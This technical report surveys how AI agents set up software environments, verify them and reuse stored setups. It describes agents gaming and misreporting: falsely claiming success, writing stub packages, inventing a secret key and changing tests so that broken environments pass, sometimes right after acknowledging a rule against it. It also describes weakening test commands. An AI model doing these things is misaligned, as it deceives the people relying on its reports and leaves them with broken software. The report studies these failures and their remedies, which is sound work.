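A search for missing imports would not have found the fault either. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) tests Python environments with pyright, a program that reads source code without running it, and counts the import statements for which pyright finds no installed package. Both pandas and NumPy were installed, so their imports would not have been counted. Eliseeva and colleagues chose this check because it is light enough to run on hundreds of repositories, and they acknowledge that it misses problems that appear only at runtime.

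Repo2Run, the setup agent that chose the wrong "docx" package, uses a stronger check, "pytest --collect-only", which loads a project's test files and lists the tests without running them. This would have exposed the pandas error if any test file imported pandas, but not a missing data file that a test opens only when it runs.

| Check | What a pass shows | A fault that can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
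| The build or installation exits with 0 | The commands reported no failure | Two packages are incompatible |
| Pyright finds no missing imports | The imported packages are present | A package crashes when Python loads it |
| Python imports the main packages | Those packages load | A part that the program loads later is missing |
| Pytest can collect the tests | The test files load | The tests fail when they run |
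| The project's tests pass | The tested functions behave as expected | An untested function fails, or a fake package satisfies the tests |
| The program completes a small real task | The parts needed for that task work | Another task needs something else |

*ResearchEnvBench* shows how much the choice of check matters. It tested four agents on setting up 44 AI research repositories. Depending on the agent, the installed software could detect the graphics processor (GPU) in 80% to 93% of the environments, but the repository's own program ran on one GPU in only 42% to 49%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, left the fewest missing imports but had the lowest rate of GPU detection.

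The Sapiens repository depends on the mmcv package. The command "import mmcv" can succeed while the training program fails, because training also needs a compiled part of mmcv that matches the installed version of PyTorch. Two agents each built an environment of more than 11 gigabytes for Sapiens, but neither environment included that part.

Agents also stop at test collection when they could easily go further. In a comparison in *SetupX*, Qwen Code had to set up a client library for the TerminusDB database. It started the database server and collected 1,499 tests, but it never ran the integration tests, which check that the client and server work together. SetupX ran them, and 122 passed.

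### Success claims and independent checks

*SetupX* measured how far a setup tool's own sign of success can mislead. It ran three specialised tools on 100 Python repositories and recorded the sign each one used: a completed Dockerfile build, an installation that exited with 0, or a normal exit from the program that runs the tests. Language-model agents then examined the finished environments. The tools' success rates were 23 to 52 percentage points higher by their own measures than in this audit.

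The largest gap was for the EnvBench tool. Pyright passed 90% of its environments, but only 38% passed when the auditing agent checked whether the dependencies could be imported inside the container. The weakest tool's pass rate on the full audit was also 38%, 54 points below the 92% for SetupX's own environments, so the EnvBench figure may cover the full audit's tests and documented commands as well as imports.

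The same team designed SetupX and the audit, and a language model gave the verdicts, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. *DeployBench* provides better evidence that agents overestimate their success, because people wrote its tests. In each of its 51 tasks, an agent receives a research paper, the paper's code and a new virtual machine. After the agent finishes, a hidden program runs a small version of an experiment from the paper and checks the output. The researchers confirmed that a correct installation could pass every test.

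Five models made 255 attempts, of which 181 failed. The agent ended the run itself in 102 of the failures and reached a time or step limit in the rest. In their final reports on those 102 runs, agents claimed success in 60 and only partial success in 32.

The 60 false claims are the main concern for an experience library. If it saved an environment whenever the agent claimed success, it would have stored 60 broken environments and at most 73 working ones, since 74 attempts passed and the agent reported only partial success in one of them. Weaker models made many of the false claims, but GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of the five, made 12 while completing 26 tasks. These models are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may judge their work better.

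All 12 of those GPT-5.3-Codex agents had run a meaningful check, but the checks were too weak or tested the wrong thing. One agent was setting up AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. It tested the repository's library on a toy model and reported success when the test passed. The paper's experiment also needs software from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and tools, but the agent had not installed it. The hidden test, which trains a real model for three steps on 64 examples, failed because a package was missing. With a correct installation, this test finishes within minutes, so checking the real task need not take long.

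*DeployBench* ran a general check for crashes and missing packages on every environment, but 99 of the 181 failures passed it. Only the test written for the particular paper caught those 99.

Agents that set up desktop software also make unreliable claims. *Gym-Anything* (2026) describes an agent that might leave a program at its setup wizard, fill it with placeholder data or skip verification. The researchers added a second agent that inspects the screenshots, logs and scripts, and runs the environment if necessary.

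An agent can make fewer false claims by claiming less. In *ResearchEnvBench*, Codex made 4 false claims about what its environments could do, compared with 20 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. Codex often left a field blank when it was uncertain, but its environments did not work much more often than Claude Code's. A library that treated blank fields as passes would lose the benefit of this caution.

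### When an agent invents the missing package

Sometimes an agent cannot install a package that a project needs, for example because the package is on a company's private server and the agent has no password. The agent should then report that it cannot finish, but it can instead write a fake package, called a stub, with the same name and just enough code to make the tests pass.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a study Robin Matter completed at Uppsala University in November 2026, tested how often agents fabricate dependencies. Matter built repositories that each required an unobtainable package. The repositories' tests could pass only if the agent created a replacement package or changed the tests, so Matter counted any passing run as fabrication.

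SetupX, running on the model Qwen3.5-Plus, fabricated the package in all 16 runs when the prompt contained no rule against it. Matter then added a rule that forbade replacements and told the agent to report that it could not configure the environment. Fabrication fell to 15 of 24 runs. In the other nine, the agent refused five times and ran out of steps four times.

Some agents broke the rule after mentioning it. One noted that it was not allowed to create a stub, then decided to write the missing package anyway, explaining, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." The logs show that the model had not overlooked the instruction, but they don't show why it acted as it did.

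Fabrication also occurred in a real project. Matter added a security check to nonebot2, a repository from SetupX's benchmark, and withheld the secret key that the check required. SetupX invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected answer to match. The prompt had no rule against any of this.

To find out what would stop the behaviour, Matter built a simpler agent and tested it with Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model had 16 runs per condition, eight on each of two impossible repositories. The table shows the number of runs in which the model cheated.

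| Change to the agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| A direct rule to stop and explain, with replacements forbidden | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| The direct rule and the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The reporting tool had no effect on its own because neither model used it. The direct rule produced most of the effect, but 13 of the Qwen runs under that rule continued to the 60-step limit. When the agent also had a reporting tool that ended the run, 15 of the 16 Qwen runs ended by reporting failure. The agents still set up a control repository that could be installed in all eight runs of every condition, so the measures did not make them give up on that project.

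The samples are small. If the true rate of fabrication were 17%, a set of 16 runs would contain no cases about one time in twenty. The difference between 3 and 0 for Qwen could also be due to chance. The earlier result of 15 in 24 runs and the later result of none are not directly comparable, because they come from different agents and different versions of the repositories.

Matter also tried the full remedy in the original systems. SetupX still cheated in 7 of 16 runs when it received the rule and could report a problem in its usual text format. It cheated in none when every action, including reporting, was a separate tool the model could call. Repo2Run still cheated in 13 of 16 runs with such tools, and the number fell to zero only after Matter replaced the main prompt and removed a repeated reminder to pass the tests.

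The study did not test what happens when an agent saves a fabricated environment and another agent reuses it, so the danger is only a plausible inference. Suppose the tide project needed a private package that corrects sensor readings, and the agent wrote a stub that returned every reading unchanged. The tests might pass, and a later agent would find a package with the right name already installed. It could analyse new measurements and produce uncorrected results without seeing an error. A repair record that recommended the stub could spread the fault to other projects.

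### Repeating the setup in a fresh container

Clean replay tests whether a setup script works without leftovers from the agent's earlier attempts. BootstrapAgent first repairs its script in a container that it keeps running, so it does not have to reinstall everything after each change. When the checks pass there, it freezes the script and runs it in a new container. If the setup commands, the diagnostic checks or the minimal test fail in the new container, BootstrapAgent returns to repairing the script.

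In the tide project, the agent might have installed NumPy 1.26.4 by hand and forgotten to add the command to the script. The tests would pass in the old container, but in the new one the script would install NumPy 2 and pandas would fail to load. Li and colleagues list other leftovers that can hide a fault this way, including temporary environment variables, cached packages and a working directory that the agent changed by hand.

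Repeating the full installation after every repair would be slow. Fu and colleagues found that making repairs in a running container instead reduced the median time by 30% to 43%, depending on the benchmark. The final replay only slightly increased the number of repositories for which BootstrapAgent produced working scripts, from 193 to 197 of 212. The replay matters more for agents that often leave repairs out of the script, as HerAgent did when Li and colleagues stopped it from copying its fixes back.

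But a replay repeats checks that HerAgent wrote itself, and they can miss a fault in the new container just as they did in the old one. In one experiment, Li and colleagues had HerAgent rewrite failed blocks from scratch instead of repairing them. Of 54 setup scripts, 49 passed the replay, but only 40 also passed the benchmark's own test.

A replay will not expose a fake package if the script creates it, because the new container will contain the same fake. Repo2Run is designed to rebuild the environment from a Dockerfile, yet the Uppsala study found that Repo2Run still marked most fabricated runs as successful. A replay also happens soon after the original setup, when the same package versions are usually still available, so it cannot show that the script will work next year.

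Once the script passes its replay in a new container, saving that container is safer than saving the agent's old one, because the new container's contents come from the tested script. The replay does not test the old container, which may still contain the leftovers the replay was meant to exclude. HerAgent saves the new container and supplies it with the script and a validation report.

### Keeping the agent from weakening the test

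An agent whose test keeps failing can repair the environment or change the test. In the tide project, it could replace "pytest tests/test_load.py" with "python --version", which passes on any machine with Python. The new script would also pass a clean replay.

BootstrapAgent has several protections against this. Before the first installation attempt, it makes a plan that includes what the final test should establish and which repository files support that choice. During repairs, the agent may propose only small changes to the existing script. A separate sanity check then compares the changed script with the original plan, the evidence from the repository and the strongest test that can run locally. If the agent has weakened the test, it must propose another repair. BootstrapAgent also rejects commands that hide failures, such as a test command that returns 0 even when the tests fail.

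Fu and colleagues report that the sanity check caught false successes in 11 of 212 repositories, or about 5%, which is enough to matter in a large library. They do not report how many weakened tests escaped the check, so its error rate is unknown.

The check also depends on the quality of the original plan. If the planned test only loads the tide data, the agent can leave the test unchanged and still save an environment in which the forecasts fail. An unchanged test also helps little if the agent has changed what it tests, for example by installing a stub. According to Fu and colleagues, BootstrapAgent establishes that a repository is ready for local use, but not that its results are correct.

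### The Prosecutor-Judge audit

SetupX gives the final decision to two agents that did not do the installation. The first, the Prosecutor, looks for faults and has full access to the container. *SetupX* sets out its work in a fixed order:

1. Identify the programming language and build tool.
2. Import the main dependencies with the same Python installation that the setup agent configured.
3. Try some of the commands and examples in the README.
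4. Run the project's tests.
5. Decide whether each failure comes from the setup or from the project itself.
6. Compare these findings with an earlier check that SetupX made during setup.

The Prosecutor also reads the record of the setup agent's actions. It is instructed to be sceptical and to bring a charge when in doubt. In the tide project, it might charge that pandas does not load and cite the NumPy error. The second agent, the Judge, would then run one or two commands to test that charge. The Judge dismisses a charge if its evidence is wrong, if it concerns an optional dependency, or if an outside factor caused the failure. The environment fails the audit if the Judge upholds any charge.

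This arrangement has two advantages over a single test. The Prosecutor tries documented commands, so it can find faults in features that the project's tests do not cover, and the audit can examine a project with few tests or none. The Judge considers the cause of each failure, so a bug in the project does not automatically count against the installation.

The Judge does not look for new faults, however, so any fault the Prosecutor overlooks will pass. The Prosecutor tries only some of the README's commands and may skip one that a later task needs. In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-Plus did the setup and filled both audit roles. Separate conversations keep the auditors from simply continuing the setup agent's reasoning, but all three agents may share a mistaken idea of what counts as a working installation.

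Fabricated packages are especially hard to detect. The Prosecutor can find the commands that created a stub in the setup record, so it has a better chance of detecting one than a test that looks only at the final result. But it still has to recognise that writing the package was wrong. The Uppsala study found that SetupX marked most fabricated runs as successful. It does not separate the final audit's errors from those of the earlier check, so it is unclear how well the audit itself detects fabrication.

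## Matching a stored item to a new task

An environment that passes every check for one project can still be wrong for the next. Before an agent reuses anything from its library, it has to find items that resemble the new task and decide whether any are similar enough to use. Most systems have a well-defined search method, but few have a clear rule for making that decision.

### From a task to a shortlist

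Suppose a library holds the tide project's environment and repair records, and a user asks for an analysis of river levels. The river project also pins pandas 2.0.3. A typical search has five steps:

1. Describe the new task in words, using the user's request, the repository's files or an error message.
2. Turn the description into a vector, as SetupX does when it looks for duplicate records.
3. Find the stored items with the most similar vectors, usually by cosine similarity.
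4. Have a language model read this shortlist and reorder it, a step called reranking.
5. Decide whether to use the best items, adapt them or build from scratch.

Systems differ in which part of a stored item they compare with the new task. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, index each record by the situation in which an agent should use it. Their system retrieves five records, can rerank them, and rewrites them as a single piece of guidance for the new task.

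The search can also compare exact wording. *AGENT KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested search by wording, by meaning and by both. When the query was a summary of the agent's work so far, the combined method did best, beating meaning alone by up to nine percentage points. When the query was a critique of the agent's mistakes, no method was best on every test. For setup problems, wording probably deserves some weight, because a message such as "numpy.dtype size changed" identifies a fault more precisely than a general description.

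If the search fails to find a suitable item (a miss), the agent has to make a cold start, but the user is no worse off than without a library.

A false match can do more harm. If it crashes at once, the agent can fall back on a new installation, but some false matches run normally. Suppose the agent loads an image with pandas 1.5 for the river project, whose data include the dates 12/01/2020 and 13/01/2020. With its default settings, pandas 1.5 reads the first as 1 December and the second as 13 January and prints only a warning, so the analysis would finish with some readings in the wrong month. Pandas 2 would stop with an error.

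A stricter similarity threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. A strict threshold makes sense for whole images, since an unnoticed wrong answer is usually worse than a rebuild. The threshold can be looser for repair records if the agent tries each fix in a snapshot it can discard.

Many systems don't explicitly test whether a stored item fits the new task. OpenAgent, for example, lets a model choose from short descriptions. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, finds that memory systems generally pass on the selected experience without testing whether its assumptions hold for the current task.

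*MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on old versions of repositories, so it has to rebuild many environments. Its builder tries fixed rules first, then a stored solution, and finally an agent. It saves each validated solution with the conditions under which it applies. For the tide project's NumPy record, the condition could be that the pandas version is older than 2.2.2, the first release that works with NumPy 2. A program can check such a condition exactly, whereas a similarity score only indicates that two problems may be related.

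### Searching for problems before they occur

EnvPilot searches its library before the installation starts. A model reads the repository's README, configuration files and automated test scripts, and fills in a profile with the language version, package manager, system packages, and build and test commands. It then uses the profile to write several questions about likely problems. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question is how to make PyTorch 1.8 work with Python 3.9 on Linux.

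EnvPilot compares each question with the problem field of every stored record, which gives one ranked list per question. It merges the lists by reciprocal rank fusion:

```
score(record) = sum over all questions of  1 / (60 + rank)
```

Here, "rank" is the record's position in the list for that question, and 60 is the usual value of a constant that limits the advantage of first place. The table shows an invented ranking for the river project. Question 1 is about pandas and NumPy versions, question 2 about compiling packages, and question 3 about tests that fail on import.

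| Record | Rank for question 1 | Rank for question 2 | Rank for question 3 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install a NumPy version below 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.0479 |
| Upgrade pip and reinstall | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0476 |
| Install a C compiler | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.0456 |
| Add the project folder to Python's path | 12 | 15 | 1 | 0.0436 |

The NumPy record's score is 1/62 + 1/64 + 1/62, or 0.0479, which is the highest even though the record isn't first in any list. First place is worth 0.0164 and tenth place 0.0143, so a record that ranks fairly high for every question beats one that ranks first for only one. This scoring is useful when the questions are guesses, since some will be about problems that never occur. But it also favours generic advice, and "upgrade pip" is a close second here.

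The formula also discards the similarity scores. A record at the top of a list gets 1/61 whether it matches the question closely or is only the closest of several poor matches. Chen and colleagues describe no minimum similarity, so EnvPilot could give the agent ten records even if none suited the project.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the predicted questions helped. EnvPilot set up 67.0% of its 112 test projects when it searched the library with text directly from the README and test scripts, and 75.0% when it used the profile and predicted questions. That is a difference of nine projects, but the full system's results varied by as much between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

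They also varied the number of records given to the agent. The success rate rose from 64.3% with no records to 68.8% with five and 75.0% with ten, then fell to 74.1% with fifteen and 71.4% with twenty. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to irrelevant advice that distracts the model. This is plausible, but the agent set up only four fewer projects with twenty records than with ten. The same experiment weakens the evidence that the library hurts C and C++ projects, because the agent set up 16 of the 25 with no records, 15 with ten and 20 with fifteen.

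Even relevant advice can complicate an easy job. On one version of pytest, an agent without the library succeeded by running a plain install command. EnvPilot, which had records of harder cases, tried elaborate checks and cleanup first and failed.

### Weighing past success against fit

SetupX searches its library during the installation, when something has gone wrong. A separate retrieval agent combines a summary of the container's current state with the raw error text, and a vector search finds ten candidates. SetupX ranks them by a score that includes how often each one has worked before:

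```
score = similarity × (1 + success rate) × tier factor
```

The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of uses. The tier factor depends on the record's history:

| History of the record | Tier factor |
| --- | --- |
| At least five uses, with a success rate of 20% or more | 1.5 |
| At least five uses, with a success rate below 10% | 0.6 |
| Anything else, including no uses | 1.0 |

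The published record on Poetry version conflicts had succeeded in 37 of 63 uses. Suppose its similarity to a new problem is 0.80, and an untried record has a similarity of 0.90:

```
Poetry record:   0.80 × (1 + 37/63) × 1.5 = 1.90
Untried record:  0.90 × (1 + 0)     × 1.0 = 0.90
```

The Poetry record scores more than twice as high although it is the poorer fit. It would stay ahead of the untried record until its similarity fell below 0.38. Some preference for tested advice is reasonable, since a new record may be wrong. But the Poetry record's successes came on earlier problems, and the current one may be different.

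The requirements for a high score are also low. A record that has worked once in five uses enters the top tier, where its similarity is multiplied by 1.8. A record that has worked in its only use gets a multiplier of 2. *SetupX* reports that the thresholds were chosen to divide the current records fairly evenly among the tiers, which does not show that they lead to the best choices.

Old successes do not expire, because the published update rule only adds to the counters and the formula does not use dates. Later failures can lower the success rate, but only slowly when a record has a long history, so the counters take a long time to show that such a record is out of date. The Poetry record, for example, would need 123 more uses in a row without a success before it lost its place in the top tier.

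The reranking step can correct a poor order. A language model reads the candidates in full and picks at most three. It is told to put advice that directly addresses the current problem first and to drop anything unrelated, so the untried record could still rank first. The model should also judge whether a record's past failures happened in similar circumstances. It has little basis for judging this from the published Poetry record, which gives the number of failures but doesn't describe them.

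### Tests with reranking removed and noise added

SetupX repeated its test on 100 Python repositories with different versions of the search. Without reranking, the agent received the first three results of the vector search. The noisy library contained 600 real records and 1,770 artificial ones.

| Records | Reranking | Repositories set up, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 82 |
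| Clean | Yes | 92 |
| Clean | No | 86 |
| Noisy | Yes | 88 |
| Noisy | No | 81 |

With clean records, reranking accounted for six of the ten additional successes. With noisy records and no reranking, the agent did no better than with no library. The researchers also ran the version with clean records and reranking on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, instead of Qwen3.5-Plus. The result was again 92, at more than ten times the cost. These are single runs, so differences of a few repositories may be due to chance.

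The artificial records were designed to be hard for vector search to distinguish from real ones. About a third were copies of real records with a different Python version, operating system or set of tools. Others combined parts of three unrelated records or replaced specific advice with vague instructions such as "check the Python version".

This noise may be easier to handle than bad advice in a working library. The altered copies still contained the original advice, which may have been correct. The artificial records also had no history of use, so the scoring formula would rank them below real records with past successes. The formula would not penalize a misleading record in this way if it had worked a few times by luck. The researchers never tested the system without the success rate and tier factor, so it is unclear whether that part of the formula helps.

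Records improved results overall, but SetupX failed with them on two repositories, trax and neuralforecast, that it set up successfully without them. Bad advice from the records may have caused these failures, though a second run without records might also have failed.

Tang and colleagues found more of these reversals on 165 general assistant tasks. With GPT-4.1, their shared library corrected 25 errors, but 15 new ones appeared. With Claude 3.7, it corrected 22, and 11 new ones appeared. The agents made a second attempt after receiving the retrieved advice, and their settings allowed random variation, so some answers would probably have changed without the advice. Still, a library can improve the average while making many individual results worse.

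### Reusing the nearest environment in a project's history

When the new task concerns a repository already in the library, an agent can match by date instead of meaning, because versions of a project from around the same time usually need nearly the same software.

In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to create 100,000 programming tasks from pull requests in 5,200 repositories. Building an environment for every pull request would have cost too much, so an agent built them for at most ten per repository. Each remaining pull request ran in the environment built for the pull request with the closest number. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so the numbers roughly track when each was opened. If a repository had environments for pull requests 1,180 and 1,300, number 1,210 would use the one for 1,180.

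When Zhao and colleagues tested a pull request in an environment built for a different one, they kept the pull request only if its tests passed. Each repository contributed 19 tasks on average, and at least nine of those must have reused an environment in this way.

The environment with the nearest pull request number can still be on the wrong side of a major change. If the project moved to pandas 2 at pull request 1,200, the environment for 1,300 would suit 1,210 better than the one for 1,180. This does little harm when researchers are building a large collection of tasks, because they can discard a pull request that fails. They also have the finished code change and know which tests should pass with it. An agent working on a user's unfinished change cannot discard the task, and when a test fails, it has to work out whether the code or the environment caused the failure.

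*SWE-Next* (2026), another project that creates programming tasks, uses one shared environment per repository per quarter and adds each version's code separately. The rationale is that a project's main dependencies usually change much more slowly than its code. If the shared environment fails to build or does not suit a particular version, SWE-Next builds one for that version instead of losing the task.

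### When the agent copies a poor match

The outcome of a false match depends on whether the agent notices it. Most of the evidence comes from agents that reuse notes, examples or earlier actions, not from agents that load saved images.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following". It helps when the stored example is correct and suitable, but it also spreads mistakes. An agent that answered questions about patient records reached 38.9% accuracy when only correct past answers were added to its library. When every answer was added, accuracy was 13.0%, lower than the 16.9% the agent achieved with a fixed set of 100 examples. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

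*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) provides more direct evidence that bad advice causes errors. The researchers chose retail tasks for which the search had returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They ran the tasks with and without the lesson, keeping the other retrieved items. Removing the lesson raised the success rate from 40% to 55% and reduced repetitions of the particular error from 50% to 30%. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it. Each condition had 60 runs, so the improvement from removal is nine runs and its exact size is uncertain.

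A stored procedure that is correct for its original task can also be harmful in a new one. *STRATA* (2026) describes an example from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The task was to find a living thing, and an agent without memory solved it. An agent using a memory system called Hermes was given a stored procedure for a similar-sounding task with the opposite goal. It followed the procedure exactly and scored -100 with one model and -80 with another.

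STRATA addresses this by linking records with opposite goals, so that a search that finds one also returns a warning and the procedure for the correct goal. With links created by a rule, the ScienceWorld score rose from 78.7 to 96.7. The warning appeared in all three tasks designed as traps, but the agent still had to heed it. Similar links could help in a library of repair records, for example between "install NumPy below 2" and "upgrade pandas to work with NumPy 2".

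An answer copied from an earlier task may look reasonable but be wrong for the new one. In an experiment in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars on GitLab, a code-hosting service. The right response was "N/A", and the system stored a lesson to return "N/A" if no project exceeded the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and returned "N/A", although suitable projects existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version of the system stored instructions for sorting the projects and checking their stars, and the agent then succeeded in all 24 attempts. The researchers had changed two parts of the system at once, so they could not tell what caused the improvement.

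The new lesson worked because it made the agent look at the current data. Agents that already have an example often skip that step. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simple calendar, email and to-do tasks. In tests where agents without experience looked up the instructions in 70% to 100% of runs, agents that had done a similar task before looked them up in at most 6%. They skipped the lookup about as often when their experience was out of date as when it was still valid.

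In these tests, the tool had changed since the earlier task, so the experience was out of date rather than a false match. But the same habit could also hide a false match. When the instructions were complete, the agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. The problem was less severe when the agents retrieved notes than when the earlier conversation was still in their context, but it persisted.

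Coding agents show a similar pattern. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that agents solved without memory but failed when given memories from other types of work. Some retrieved memories looked relevant but led the agent to make wrong assumptions, which it then confirmed with superficial checks. In other cases, the agent applied a generally good practice that conflicted with the task's requirements.

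Whether borrowed experience helps can also depend on the new task, so a library's record on one type of task is a poor guide to its value on another. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from each of three other settings improved results on SWE-bench, which tests agents on real software bugs. But memory from other settings lowered the success rate on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps.

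A stored item can be written in a way that makes it safer to reuse. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the horizontal controls reverse between levels. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the old direction into the next level, where it was wrong. In two of those runs, the agent then rewrote its script to require the direction as an input each time. A setup script could likewise require the Python or pandas version as an input, so that a later agent has to read the new project's requirements before running it.

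## How much work reuse saves

To measure the value of a stored setup, Fu and colleagues had Claude Code set up the same projects twice. The projects came from the three benchmarks they had used to test BootstrapAgent, which contain 212 repositories in total. The project folder included the contract BootstrapAgent had saved in the warm run, but the researchers hid it for the cold run. Both runs ended with the same verification commands and had the same limits of 30 minutes and $3.

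The table gives the medians, with the warm figure as a fraction of the cold one in brackets.

| Benchmark | Time, cold and warm | Active tokens, cold and warm | Total tokens, cold and warm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExecutionAgent (50 repositories, several languages) | 285 s, 112 s (0.39) | 38.9K, 19.6K (0.50) | 597.9K, 115.7K (0.19) |
| Installamatic (40, Python) | 338 s, 282 s (0.84) | 41.6K, 36.6K (0.88) | 594.4K, 312.6K (0.53) |
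| Repo2Run (122, Python) | 392 s, 310 s (0.79) | 50.8K, 43.1K (0.85) | 797.8K, 526.9K (0.66) |
| All three | 346 s, 250 s (0.72) | 46.3K, 36.9K (0.80) | 710.7K, 419.4K (0.59) |

Fu and colleagues summarise the result as a 25.9% cut in tokens and a 22.3% cut in build time. Neither figure matches the change in the overall medians, which fell by 20% for active tokens, 41% for total tokens and 28% for time. They do not explain the difference, but they may have averaged each project's savings, which need not equal the change in the median.

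The saving was largest on ExecutionAgent, whose projects include C, C++ and Java programs. An agent starting from scratch probably has more to discover in those projects than in a Python project with a requirements file.

The cold agent received the verification commands, which it would normally have to find, so a true cold start might take more work than the experiment shows. But Fu and colleagues attribute part of the warm saving to partly built environments and existing build files, and they do not describe resetting the machine between runs, so some of the saving may come from what earlier runs left on the machine rather than from the contract.

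### Why the two token counts differ

Fu and colleagues don't define "active tokens", but they separately recorded cache reads, the discounted re-reading of earlier text. The active count probably excludes these reads, and the total includes them.

A shorter run reduces re-reading more than new text. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent re-reads all earlier steps each time, a contract that shortens the setup from 30 steps to 20 cuts new text by a third and re-reading by 56%, from 435,000 tokens to 190,000.

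The saving in money lies between the two. If a cached token cost a tenth as much as an active one, the saving would be about 69% using the ExecutionAgent medians and about 27% using the Repo2Run medians. These are rough estimates, because Fu and colleagues recorded the estimated cost of each run but published only the times and token counts.

### When a stored setup pays for itself

Reuse pays once the savings add up to more than the library has cost:

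```
n × s > B + K + C

n = number of reuses        B = cost of building the item
s = saving per reuse        K = cost of storing it
                            C = cost of checking it
```

Builds with BootstrapAgent took a median of 43,800 tokens and 24.6 minutes, including the clean replay. Dividing either figure by the amount saved per reuse gives the number of reuses needed to break even, assuming storage and later checks use no tokens or time.

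| Benchmark | Active tokens saved per reuse | Reuses to recover the tokens | Time saved per reuse | Reuses to recover the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExecutionAgent | 19.3K | 3 | 173 s | 9 |
| Installamatic | 5.0K | 9 | 56 s | 27 |
| Repo2Run | 7.7K | 6 | 82 s | 18 |

The token columns compare tokens used in building with active tokens saved later, but the two are probably not comparable. BootstrapAgent built the contracts with a DeepSeek model, and Fu and colleagues describe the 43,800 build tokens as total usage, while the savings are active tokens in Claude Code. In total tokens, each reuse saved more than 270,000 on every benchmark, so a single reuse would be enough to recover the tokens used in building.

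Prices also favour reuse. Pan and colleagues list a later version of the same DeepSeek model at no more than $0.66 per million tokens, which would put the building cost below three cents. They list Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens. If Claude Code ran on that model, saving 5,000 tokens would be worth at least 2.5 cents, and even the Installamatic contracts would recover their building cost on the second reuse.

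Contracts for difficult repositories need more reuses before they save tokens overall. A contract at the 90th percentile took 169,200 tokens to build, which would take 34 reuses to recover at Installamatic's rate of saving. BootstrapAgent also failed to produce a working contract for 15 of the 212 repositories, and the tokens spent on those have to be recovered by reusing the other 197 contracts.

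The time columns look discouraging because they count all 24.6 minutes as extra work. If someone needs the project anyway, the first agent has to set it up with or without a library. A cold start took a median of about six minutes, so making the contract adds about 19, which can run in the background after the user has a result. A cold start used slightly more active tokens than a contract did.

Checking before each reuse reduces the total saving more than checking once at the start, because the tokens each check uses are subtracted from the saving on every reuse. If each check used 3,000 tokens, the Installamatic saving would shrink from 5,000 to 2,000 tokens per reuse, and it would take 22 reuses to break even instead of 9.

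### The cost of keeping images

A contract is a few text files and takes almost no storage space, but images are much larger. In tests on 200 Python repositories, Pan and colleagues measured mean image sizes from just under 1 GB for Claude Code to 4.1 GB for Repo2Run. Their system, Graph2Env, produced 180 images with a mean size of 3.3 GB. Keeping them all would take almost 600 GB if they shared no layers.

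Much of that space is avoidable. Graph2Env installed compilers for 139 of the 200 repositories and seldom cleared the download caches of pip or the system installer.

If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping a 3.3 GB image costs 33 cents a month. Setting up a repository with HerAgent cost 18 to 45 cents, so an image that an agent loads less than once a month could cost more to keep than to rebuild. The owner might still keep it for speed, or because the original packages may disappear. A library could keep images for its busiest projects and only setup scripts for the rest.

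### Repair records and the success rate

Repair records help more by preventing setups from failing than by shortening them. Chen and colleagues compared EnvPilot with SWE-agent, the general coding agent it was built on, using a DeepSeek model for both. EnvPilot set up a median of 84 of 112 projects (75.0%) over three runs, and SWE-agent set up 70 (62.5%). The language model that judged the results agreed with human reviewers on 451 of 460 runs.

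EnvPilot made 28 model calls per task, compared with 31 for SWE-agent. But the retrieved records lengthen the prompt, so EnvPilot used more tokens per task (220,000 compared with 200,000) and cost more (6.3 cents compared with 5.8). Including the cost of failed attempts, each working environment cost about 8.4 cents with EnvPilot and 9.3 cents with SWE-agent. These figures leave out the cost of the 781 earlier runs that supplied the records and the cost of extracting them.

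The gain was larger with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. With it, SWE-agent set up 27 of the 112 projects and EnvPilot set up 52. GPT-3.5, also a weaker model, similarly gained more from OpenAgent's stored notes.

Chen and colleagues describe how records changed the agent's work on Nuxt, a web framework. Without records, the agent installed an outdated version of Node, missed a build step the tests needed, and repeated generic fixes until it failed. With records, it chose the right version and built the project before testing. When a browser needed for the tests was missing, it ran the command that had solved the same problem before. Even with records, EnvPilot failed on Nuxt in one of the three benchmark runs because its shell could not find a package manager it had just installed.

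### An outside test of SetupX

Most of these results come from the teams that built the systems. Pan and colleagues did not build SetupX, but they tested it as a rival to Graph2Env, which tracks a project's requirements in a graph. They loaded SetupX's published experience library as read-only, so the agent could use old records but not add new ones. Every agent ran on the same DeepSeek model, with at most 100 model calls and two hours per repository.

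| Agent | Repositories where pytest could collect the tests | Average share of known tests that passed | Mean tokens | Mean steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% | 1.40 million | 34.1 |
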